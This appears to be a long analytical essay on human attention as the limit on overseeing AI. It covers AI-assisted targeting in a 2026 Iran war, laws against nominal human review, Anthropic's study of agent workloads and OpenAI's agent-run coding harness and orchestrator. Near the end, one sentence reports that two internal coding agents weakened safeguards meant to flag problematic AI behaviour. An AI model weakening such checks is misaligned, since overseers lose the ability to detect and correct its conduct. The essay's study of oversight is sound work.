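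The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets using Maven within 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to put this number next to Cigna's 1.2 seconds and Lavender's 20, but it measures something different. It is the interval between targets. The time each target received also depends on how many people were approving them. If N approvers work in parallel around the clock and each target needs one of them, the time available is

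86.4 seconds × N

One approver would have 86 seconds per target, ten would have about 14 minutes, and 50 would have 72 minutes. No public source gives the number of approvers. Several people may also have to approve the same target, which adds reviewer time for each one. Planners can also review a fixed target, such as a naval base, months before a war begins, so that review doesn't have to fit into the 24 hours. The first-day total is therefore compatible with both careless and careful review. It shows only that the approvals took many approvers, a lot of preparation, or very little time per target.

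The first-day rate didn't last either. The remaining 12,000 targets over the next four weeks or so average a little over 400 a day, or roughly one every three and a half minutes.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, said that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. Cigna similarly used scorecards that counted cleared cases.

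### The school in Minab

On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, and wounded at least 95 others, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Air Force Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school also had its own website.

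In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation appeared to show that the US military had struck the school, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times had reported the same day that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that the people choosing targets had missed a note an intelligence analyst wrote years earlier about changes at the site, and that the military's systems didn't exchange information with each other.

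Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. They say reviewers were working from outdated information and, without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones, had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

Semafor's sources may well be right, but if the reviewers saw only the old entry, an hour's review would have ended in the same approval as a minute's, and their approval was no check on this fault, however conscientious they were. They would have been in a similar position to Cigna's doctors, who could see the codes but not the patient. An analyst had noticed the change, but nobody did the integration work of reconciling that analyst's note with the target list. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* sensibly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but a reviewer needs some cue to do so, and here the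 cue was in a file the reviewer apparently didn't have.

Looking for such a cue would not have taken very much work. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to compare an old and a new photograph of each target and search for public information about the building. For 1,000 targets, this is 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. The planners could have done this before the war, because a strike on a building that has stood for years is not, in Drexler's terms, a tactical decision that a machine has to make in an instant.

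By mid-July 2026 the US government had not published its findings on the school strike. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school, and that the administration had yet to accept the blame directly. Later that month lawmakers demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post, relaying a CNN report in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, said that an independent investigation had been interviewing service members since March. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven identified the school as a target, but Woodcock and Dorsey write that the Defense Department had still issued no official statement four and a half months after the strike.

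### What the law requires beyond a signature

After the Cigna reports, California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, wording broad enough to make Cigna's argument about the word "algorithm" irrelevant. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. This addresses the fault in PxDx, because a doctor who sees only the two codes hasn't considered any of these. The act also calls for periodic review of the tool's performance, but not of the doctors'.

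Its reach is limited because many large US employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied this kind of reasoning to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the involvement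 of Uber's staff was little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

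This comes close to a test for nominal approval, since it depends on what determined the outcome and not on who signed. But a lender may be right to follow very accurate scores nearly every time. To distinguish that lender from one that follows scores without thinking, a court would also need to know how often the lender overrules wrong scores, and the SCHUFA judgment doesn't require that evidence. Article 22 also allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract needs them, or where a law authorises them. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention afterwards, which is a form of appeal. Cigna's estimate of 5% suggests that few people would use it.

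Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

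| Rule | Minimum time | Competence | Power to refuse | What the reviewer must consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | None | Licensed, and competent in the clinical issues | Implied, since only the professional may decide | Provider's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances |
| GDPR Article 22 | None | In the guidelines only | In the guidelines only | All relevant data, in the guidelines only |
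| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | None | Yes, with training | Yes | Not specified, though the reviewer must be able to interpret the output |

None of the three rules sets a minimum review time, and a fixed minimum would probably not work well, because cases differ too much and a reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. Review time is more useful as evidence. The judge in the Cigna case concluded without a statutory minimum that 1.2 seconds, if true, was not oversight. An insurer that has to show its doctors considered a medical history will struggle if its own spreadsheets show that they never had time to open one. An outside auditor could also test reviewers by slipping known errors into the queue, though none of the rules requires this.

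The AI Act would probably not cover either American system, even if they operated in Europe. It excludes software that only executes rules written by people, which describes PxDx fairly well, and it excludes military uses. The law of war governs targeting. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. That duty sets no minimum time either, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, which usually favours an officer under fire. It favours a military less if it chose the day the war began and could have looked at a newer photograph of the building the week before.

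## Anthropic's own staff: measuring the attention bottleneck

At Cigna and in the Israeli army, outsiders had to use leaked records and anonymous testimony to work out how much attention each decision got. Anthropic has published figures on its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the company's AI agents can produce.

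### How the study counted agent work

Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees. Anthropic published charts and summary figures without the underlying data, so nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis.

In August 2026, agents that staff directed worked six hours for every hour of staff time. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, explains that agent hours include the time an agent spends generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. Hours worked by helper agents that an agent starts also count. The measure covers only sessions that an employee started, so it leaves out agents that run entirely on their own.

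The figure for human hours is the number of employees times an assumed 40 hours a week. If employees actually work 50 hours, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8.

Six to one comes to 240 agent hours a week per person, which one and a half agents running day and night would supply, so it also doesn't mean that each employee keeps six agents busy all day. Use probably varies widely between employees as well. At OpenAI, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the median employee had the coding agent Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. If Anthropic's staff differ as much, the typical employee is far below six to one and a small group accounts for much of the total.

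### Reading everything the agents write

AI models produce text in tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. To estimate how long staff would need to read all their agents' output, Wilmers and colleagues assumed 0.75 words a token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 / 250 / 60

An employee whose agents write 400,000 tokens a week would have 300,000 words to read, which takes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. That is half of a 40-hour week, about what the researchers found for non-technical staff. By this formula, every 20,000 tokens take an hour to read.

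The figures differ enormously between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists four of them, and the formula gives the number of tokens behind each:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
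| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read it all even without sleeping.

No engineer needs to read all of this output, since much of it is presumably code that tests can check or intermediate steps that nobody will use again. But 250 words a minute is a speed for easy prose, and an employee who has to answer for a contract or a piece of code reads much more slowly. If only a twentieth of the output needed human review, at 100 words a minute, an engineer would need 53 hours a week to read it, still more than a full working week, while someone in marketing would need an hour and a half. So the claim that attention is the bottleneck holds up well for engineers and researchers, but for marketing it depends on how much of the output needs review.

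These figures also allow a rough guess at how long a person needs to understand an hour of machine work, which the experiments with robots and drones never measured. If everyone in engineering and research directed agents at the 19-to-1 rate, each would have 760 agent hours a week and 424 hours of reading, or about 0.56 hours of reading for each agent hour. By the fan-out formula, a person who read everything could keep fewer than three agents busy, however long each one could work alone.

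### Agents that wait for a person

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input. For every 10 minutes of work, an agent therefore waited another 40 on average.

The 80% waiting share may reflect office hours more than overloaded staff. A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76%, outside work. If a session stayed open all week and its owner answered instantly whenever she was at work, the agent could still spend 76% of the week waiting. Wilmers and colleagues excluded waits of more than 30 minutes from their count of agent hours. Unless they also excluded long waits from the waiting share, nights, weekends and meetings could account for most of the 80%.

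An agent left waiting overnight is still waiting for a person, since it would have kept working if it could finish alone. So the 80% does measure how much the agents depend on people, but it doesn't show how much faster the work would go if staff had more attention to give during the day. The reading estimate is better evidence of a shortage of attention, because it doesn't depend on when anyone is at their desk.

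Agents can also lose time for reasons unrelated to people. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes one night in which a Claude Code session managed other agents while they built 11 features for an iPhone app. No person took part, yet the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest included test runs, builds and idle gaps. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Wilmers and colleagues count time spent on tools as work, so such delays probably come on top of the 80%.

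Hochstein raises a different objection, that the study never discusses whether idle agents matter to the business. A waiting agent uses almost no computing, so its idle time costs little. If people are expensive and agents are cheap, a sensible company would keep some agents waiting so that an employee who finishes one task always has another to pick up. The delay matters more when the work is urgent, such as a fix for software that customers can't use, than when it is a tidying job that can wait a few days.

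Anthropic's agents are poor at distinguishing urgent requests from minor ones. One engineer compared them to children, where one says "I need my juice box opened" as urgently as another reports a cut finger. Suppose 12 requests are waiting, each takes 10 minutes, and only one is urgent. An engineer who handles them in random order reaches the urgent one after 55 minutes on average, but she could start with it if she knew which it was. Some staff have built agents that sort the requests from other agents, which could shorten that wait without anyone working faster.

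Agents could also ask less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that rely on the same person for answers. Each agent's task is missing one requirement, and in each period the agent can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. A question that an agent could have answered itself may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Once an agent has run out of other work, whether it should search again or ask depends on how many of its searches have failed. But giving an agent more independent work can make it ask sooner, presumably because it loses less by waiting for the reply, and this can increase the demand on the person.

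Total hours don't show any of this. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) recommends measuring how often people switch contexts, how long they work without interruption, and how long they take to resume a task afterward. An engineer who spends three hours on one difficult review works as long as one who answers 36 five-minute requests, but the second has probably done little that required thought. Wilmers and colleagues don't have a measure like this, which would probably be more informative about the bottleneck than the 80% figure.

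### Meta-work and meetings

Anthropic's staff have responded with meta-work, the study's term for work on how the agents run instead of on the tasks themselves. It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting ways of working. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff.

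Wilmers and colleagues used an automated classifier to judge a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries for these figures. A one-line summary is weak evidence of what someone was doing, although a rise from 10% to 22% is too large to be sampling error alone. The figures also count sessions, not hours, so a five-minute session correcting an instruction counts as much as an afternoon session building a monitor. The share of working time spent on meta-work could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

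Meta-work can save more time than it takes. If an employee spends three hours writing instructions that save her two minutes on every item she reviews, she recovers the time after 90 items, which takes three days at 30 items a day and 18 days at five. Other kinds of meta-work change what a person has to check. Staff have agents review one another's output and write performance reviews of agents, but a person still has to decide whether the reviewing agent is any good. Employees soon fill the time that meta-work saves, because they start on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives.

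The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Part of the increase comes from the company tripling in size in a year, and part from hiring in non-technical roles. But technical staff who manage nobody also spend 16% more time in meetings. Wilmers and colleagues think people now spend more time on strategy, which they have to settle by talking. That is plausible, because agents can take over much of the execution while people still have to reconcile what they each want. A larger company also needs more meetings to settle the same amount of strategy, so the 16% can't all be due to AI.

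Meetings take up hours that staff could have spent on their agents. If more meetings cut an employee's remaining time from 30 hours a week to 28, her attention load rises by 7% with no new work. Conversations also leave no record that an agent can use. According to the study, anything employees settle privately, without a log, is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged" at a company that relies so heavily on AI. An employee who settles a question with a colleague in ten minutes may then need to write the answer down for her agents.

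When hiring for this work, Anthropic's managers now look more for autonomy and judgement than for technical knowledge, and the share of junior people among new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. The new hires are probably better integrators from the first day, but Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

### Whether the agents raised output

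A shortage of attention may not be doing much damage if staff still produce much more. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (recorded changes to the code) per person as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. But revenue grew quickly over the same period, so we can't tell from these totals what the agents contributed.

To isolate the agents' effect, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They compared each person's output with her own earlier output, then subtracted whatever changed for everyone in the same month. For example, if adopters went from 2,000 to 5,000 lines of new code a month while the others went from 2,000 to 2,500 over the same period, the estimated effect would be 3,000 minus 500, or 2,500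 lines. The actual analysis found that adopters added much more code after they adopted agents.

Following the same person over time rules out the simplest objection, that better engineers adopted first. It doesn't rule out that people adopted just when they began a project that needed a lot of new code, and the researchers acknowledge that the timing wasn't random. But this could explain the whole result only if it happened to a large share of the 192. Non-adopters may also have spent more of their time reviewing adopters' pull requests, which would have reduced their own output and made adopters look better by comparison. One employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything", so people at the company who had barely used agents may be unusual in other ways too.

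A shortage of attention ought to show in the quality of the code. The researchers compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and folder, and checked how much of each somebody deleted within 90 days, deleted to fix a bug, or explicitly reverted. They found no difference in the rates of deletion and reversal.

This is good evidence that agents aren't filling Anthropic's software with obviously bad code. But people choose which tasks to give them. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, they said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. If agents still get the easier tasks within each folder, equal reversal rates mean that their code is somewhat worse than people's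 code for tasks of the same difficulty. As at the firm that He and colleagues studied, a flat reversal rate can also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the number of reversals still rises in step with the number of commits, here about fivefold.

### An unusual company that sells the product

Anthropic gains if readers believe its agents produce more than people can absorb. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic study, notes the company's interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, because its staff know the tool better than almost anyone and presumably get it more cheaply than customers do.

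Still, the company has records that outsiders don't, and some of what it reports is unflattering, such as agents that can't tell emergencies from trivial matters. Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic could be a leading indicator because it has reorganised its work around AI so thoroughly. Other AI developers do seem to be moving the same way. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building an AI model, tracked 22 of the people involved and found that the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September. People mostly used the prompts to delegate execution and reporting, and tended to decide what to study themselves. At Anthropic, the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs had risen from about 10 to 20 over the six months to August 2025.

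These are all companies that build AI, however, so they can't show whether the bottleneck reaches a law firm or a factory.

### Companies that use Claude

Three of the four researchers later conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and often said that the most valuable uses involved reorganising roles around AI. The sample ranges from long-established manufacturers and law firms to start-ups built on AI, but every company uses Claude. The interviews are also much better evidence of what kinds of problem occur than of how common they are.

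The interviews include a clear case of one person's faster work adding to other people's workload. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes what interviewees called a "Claude grenade", in which a heavy AI user sends the IT team a seven-page AI-written instruction, or has Claude email the whole company. At one firm a colleague replied to everyone that they weren't going to read the AI emails. Seven pages hold about 3,500 words, which take 14 minutes to read at the speed Anthropic assumes. If 200 people receive and read them, a message that took seconds to produce takes up 47 hours of their time.

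The people who receive such messages can't control how many arrive, so they skim or refuse. Refusing is at least honest, since the sender learns that nobody has read the message. People who skim can miss a serious fault. One chief investment officer discovered that an AI-written financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions, which a reader could easily miss in a well-presented document.

Some firms kept the load down. The operations director of a large law firm considered using AI to build a recruitment dashboard, but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost. Law firms also describe in the interviews having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors learn to judge work they no longer write. This takes more human hours per draft but trains the firms' future integrators.

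Most companies used the time they saved to do more work. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs, only 7% directly benefited employees, and about 1% gave employees more rest. Some staff hid the hours they had saved, and one executive found that they preferred to use them to walk the dog. An employee who hides ten saved hours is, in effect, limiting the demands on her own attention.

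### Hours spent supervising AI

A larger survey, the Work AI Index 2026, measured the time workers spend supervising AI. The software company Glean ran it with researchers from universities including Notre Dame, Stanford and Berkeley. It covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who mostly work on a computer, and ran from December 2025 to January 2026, according to The Context's *AI Didn't Remove the Work, It Swapped Doing for Watching* (2026). Workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean's *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week* calls "botsitting", which means giving AI context, supervising it, fixing its errors, cleaning up its work and switching between tools.

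The 6.4 hours of supervision are 37% of the time respondents spend with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. They are also 58% of the 11 hours saved, consistent with the statement in Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* that more than half of the saved work returns in another form. The net saving is 4.6 hours, unless the 11 hours already account for supervision.

Workers estimated all of these hours themselves, and other surveys give much lower figures. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a nationally representative US survey. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI at work, and it accounted for 6.3% of all work hours. Spread over the users alone, that is about 14% of their time, or 5.6 hours in a 40-hour week, a third of Glean's figure. Glean surveyed people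 who work at computers, who use AI more. It also sells workplace AI software and blames the lost hours on a lack of context, a problem it offers to solve.

Even if Glean is right about its sample, heavy supervision is probably rare in the wider workforce. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults that summer. Most workers (55%) didn't use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If supervision goes with heavy use, the attention bottleneck that Anthropic describes would affect that 9% long before everyone else.

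### Fatigue and the number of tools

Boston Consulting Group researchers studied how supervising AI affects US-based workers. They reported their findings in *Harvard Business Review*, and the design studio Big Medium quotes the main results. People whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than people whose tools needed little, and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some described a "fog" or a "buzzing" that made it hard to think. One senior engineering manager said they eventually realised they were working harder on managing the tools than on the problem.

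The study also found something like a fan-out limit. Productivity rose significantly when people went from one AI tool to two, rose by less with a third, and dipped after that. This is close to the three or four coding sessions that Anthropic's engineer Kai keeps open, but the study counted tools rather than agents, and someone can run ten agents from a single tool. People with many tools may also have had harder jobs to begin with, which could explain their lower scores.

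By contrast, people who used AI for routine work had burnout scores 15% lower than those who didn't, although unpleasant tasks still tired them mentally. That is a reason to hand over routine tasks first, as Drexler's approval model would, but also to expect the decisions left to the person to be the tiring ones.

Other surveys find no general increase in strain. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most say their mental effort hasn't changed. The two results may describe different people, since someone who uses AI to find a document has little to oversee. They could also describe the same person, because an employee who saves an hour of writing and spends it checking the AI's draft might say that her work takes as much effort as before.

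## OpenAI's engineers: handing the integrating role to an orchestrator

Anthropic's agents spend much of their time waiting for a person. Engineers at OpenAI set out to remove the reasons for waiting. First they let agents review one another's code. Then they built an orchestrator, software that does most of the managing by assigning tasks to agents, tracking them and combining their results. They published an account of each step, explaining which parts of integration they gave up and why. OpenAI sells the agents, so the accounts are partly advertising, but they also describe several things that went wrong.

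### A program nobody typed

In late August 2025, three engineers started an internal software product from an empty repository (the shared store of a program's files), with a rule that no person would write code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and development tools. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. By then the team had grown to seven, and hundreds of OpenAI's staff had used the product. The engineers estimate that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

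Progress was slow at first. The rule stopped the engineers from fixing an agent's failure themselves, so they had to work out which tool or piece of information the agent lacked and have Codex add it. The resulting tools, rules and feedback loops around the agents are the "harness" in the title. Building it was the engineers' main job, and it is what Anthropic's study calls meta-work.

Much of it consisted of writing down what engineers normally keep in their heads. An agent can use only what it can read while it works, so it can't use an agreement two people reach in a chat until somebody puts it in the repository. The team first tried one enormous instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to fuller documents, and they regularly run an agent to look for documents that no longer match the code. This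 spares people from carrying information between services, as the bicycle light's manager had to do with the legal objection, but somebody still has to notice that an objection is worth recording.

### How much there was to read

A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. Lopopolo gives the average pace as 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so reading all of them would mean

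670 × 3.5 ≈ 2,300 lines per engineer per day

If an engineer can review 200 to 400 lines an hour, which is an assumed rate rather than a measured one, 2,300 lines take roughly 6 to 12 hours. With six hours a day free for review, the attention load would be between 1 and 2, not counting time spent writing instructions.

The rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day also seems to include weekends, because three engineers at that rate would need 143 days to merge 1,500 pull requests, which is almost five calendar months. Over about 105 working days, each engineer would have to merge 4.8 pull requests a day and spend 8 to 16 hours reading them, although the later hires would have lowered each person's share.

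The repository's size is only a rough measure of how much reviewers would have had to read. It leaves out lines that agents wrote and later replaced, which would also have needed review, but includes documentation and tools that reviewers could skim. Either way, three people could hardly have read everything and still directed the agents.

### Agents reviewing agents

The first shortage the team noticed was in testing, because agents were producing changes faster than people could try them out. The engineers gave each change its own running copy of the product and let Codex click through it in a browser, take screenshots, and read the logs and performance figures. An engineer could then ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds and leave the agent to measure the startup time. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept.

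Next the team handed code review to Codex, which reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, responds to their comments, and repeats this until every agent reviewer approves. People may review a pull request but don't have to. By February 2026, an agent given one instruction could reproduce a bug, film the failure, fix the bug, film the repaired version and merge the change. It asked for human input only when it judged that a decision needed it.

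The team also reduced how much there was to reconcile. They divided each part of the product into a fixed series of layers, allowed code to depend on other layers in one direction only, and had Codex write programs that reject code that breaks these rules. The error messages explain how to fix the violation, so the agent can do it without asking. In the terms of the first section, these rules cut the number of pairs of tasks that could conflict. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers.

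Few checks can hold up a merge, on the reasoning that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible where output is low. The trade-off can be put as a simple condition. Let p be the share of pull requests that are still faulty after the agents have checked them, d the chance that a human reader catches the fault, C the hours a missed fault eventually costs, and R the hours the reading takes. Reading every pull request pays only if

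p × d × C > R

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and a careful reader catches 90% of the faults. Reading 670 lines at 300 an hour takes about 2.2 hours, so review is worthwhile only if C, the hours lost to a missed fault, exceeds 2.2 / 0.045, or about 50. Few faults in an internal test product set a team back 50 hours, so optional review was probably a reasonable policy there. The same policy would be reckless for software that could leak customers' medical records, because such a fault can do far more harm.

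The condition treats each fault as separate, but some faults spread. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, so a clumsy solution that nobody catches in October turns up in many more places by December. For a while the three-person team spent every Friday, 24 hours a week in total, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but this didn't scale. They then wrote principles into the repository and had agents regularly look for violations and propose repairs. People can approve most of these repairs in under a minute. At the assumed reading speed, a minute covers three to seven lines, so for anything longer the person is approving the idea of the repair and trusting the agents on the details.

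That trust has some support, since review agents did well on individual changes in the tests described earlier. But a coding agent and a review agent built on the same model will probably share some blind spots, and Lopopolo does not report how many faults got through. Agents can also damage the checks themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

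### From five sessions to a task board

Even with optional review, most people could comfortably manage only three to five Codex sessions at a time, according to Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, kept switching windows to get agents back on track, and found long tasks that had stalled halfway.

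By the fan-out formula, a limit of three to five sessions means that an agent could be left alone for about two to four times as long as it took to get it going again. The engineers stopped supervising sessions rather than trying to lengthen the runs or shorten the interruptions.

Their orchestrator, Symphony, takes its work from an issue tracker, a shared list where software teams record bugs and planned features as "tickets". Each ticket has a state, such as "Todo", "In Progress", "Review" or "Merging". By default, Symphony checks the list every 30 seconds and starts an agent for each open ticket, highest priority first, up to a set maximum. Each agent works in its own workspace, so its unfinished changes can't interfere with other work. If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it, waiting longer after each failure. If a person closes the ticket, Symphony stops the agent.

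Tickets can depend on one another. The team wanted to upgrade React, the software behind their web pages, but first had to move to a new build tool called Vite. They marked the upgrade as blocked by the move, and agents started the upgrade only after the move was finished. *Building Symphony*, written on frantic.im by the engineer who built the tool, describes a larger case. One ticket asked an agent to study the code and plan the replacement of a homemade framework. After a review of the plan, Symphony created more than 20 tickets in phases, and each phase opened when agents finished the one before it.

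When a change is ready to merge, the system monitors the automated tests, reruns the unreliable ones, brings the change up to date with everyone else's work and resolves any conflicts. If an agent notices a slow function or a better design outside its task, it files a ticket for people to evaluate and schedule later. Agents pick up many of these tickets too.

This removes several of the demands on people's attention measured in the experiments with robots and drones. No one has to choose which agent to help next, recall what it was doing or watch for one that has stalled. But Symphony detects only that an agent has stopped, so it misses one that is still working but building the wrong thing.

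### Which jobs moved

The four jobs of integration split unevenly:

| Job | Moved to software | Stayed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the goal | Drafting the plan, splitting it into tickets, ordering them | Filing the first ticket, approving the plan, setting priorities |
| Reconciling the results | Merge conflicts, test failures, most code review, enforcing the layers | Deciding the rules, judging whether a finished feature suits the product |
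| Settling trade-offs | Small choices within a ticket | Acceptance criteria, ambiguous problems, which experiments to keep |
| Answering for the whole | Nothing | All of it, often without having read the code |

Most of the work of dividing tasks and reconciling results moved from the engineers to the agents, much as Drexler expects in his later essays. Symphony itself only schedules and restarts agents. The agents draft the plans and resolve the conflicts, relying on documents, tests and code layers that the engineers prepared in advance.

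A stress test showed how much depends on that preparation. Symphony's builder made a simple to-do-list app with none of it, then filed a ticket called "Manage This Project", which told an agent to keep requesting new features in an endless loop. The other agents that took up the requests constantly broke each other's work, got stuck on conflicts and struggled to get the app running at all. The result was total chaos, according to frantic.im. The test was meant to check whether Symphony could handle the volume, which it did, so nobody had tried to make the app turn out well. Still, this setup is the closest example in these accounts of a fully automated integrator, and it failed at reconciling conflicting work, as the agents in Tian, Hu and Du's merged programs mostly did.

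People now make their remaining trade-offs at different times. An engineer in an interactive session could see an agent going astray and redirect it. With Symphony, people express what they want in the ticket before the work starts and judge the result at the end. Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that they lost the ability to correct an agent midway and that some results "completely missed the mark". After such failures, they add rules or tests instead of repairing the result by hand. If a loosely worded ticket leads an agent badly astray, Symphony's builder rewrites the ticket and moves it to a state called "Rework", which makes the agent start from scratch and avoid the earlier approach.

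Restarting a failed ticket loses little human time when an agent did the work. The loss is greater if other tickets depend on the failed one, or if the fault is too subtle for a reviewer to see in the finished product. The engineers still use interactive sessions for problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgement, which they say are usually the most interesting. So they give more attention to the decisions only they can make, one problem at a time, which is roughly what Osmani recommends.

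Responsibility for the whole product is the hardest part of the integrating role to assign. The team can explain why it built a feature and which checks the feature passed, but when a merged change misbehaves, there may be nobody who ever understood how it works. That is tolerable if Codex can investigate and repair the change. Lopopolo admits that the team doesn't yet know how well the design of a fully agent-written program will hold together over years, and five months is too short to find out.

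### What the sixfold rise measures

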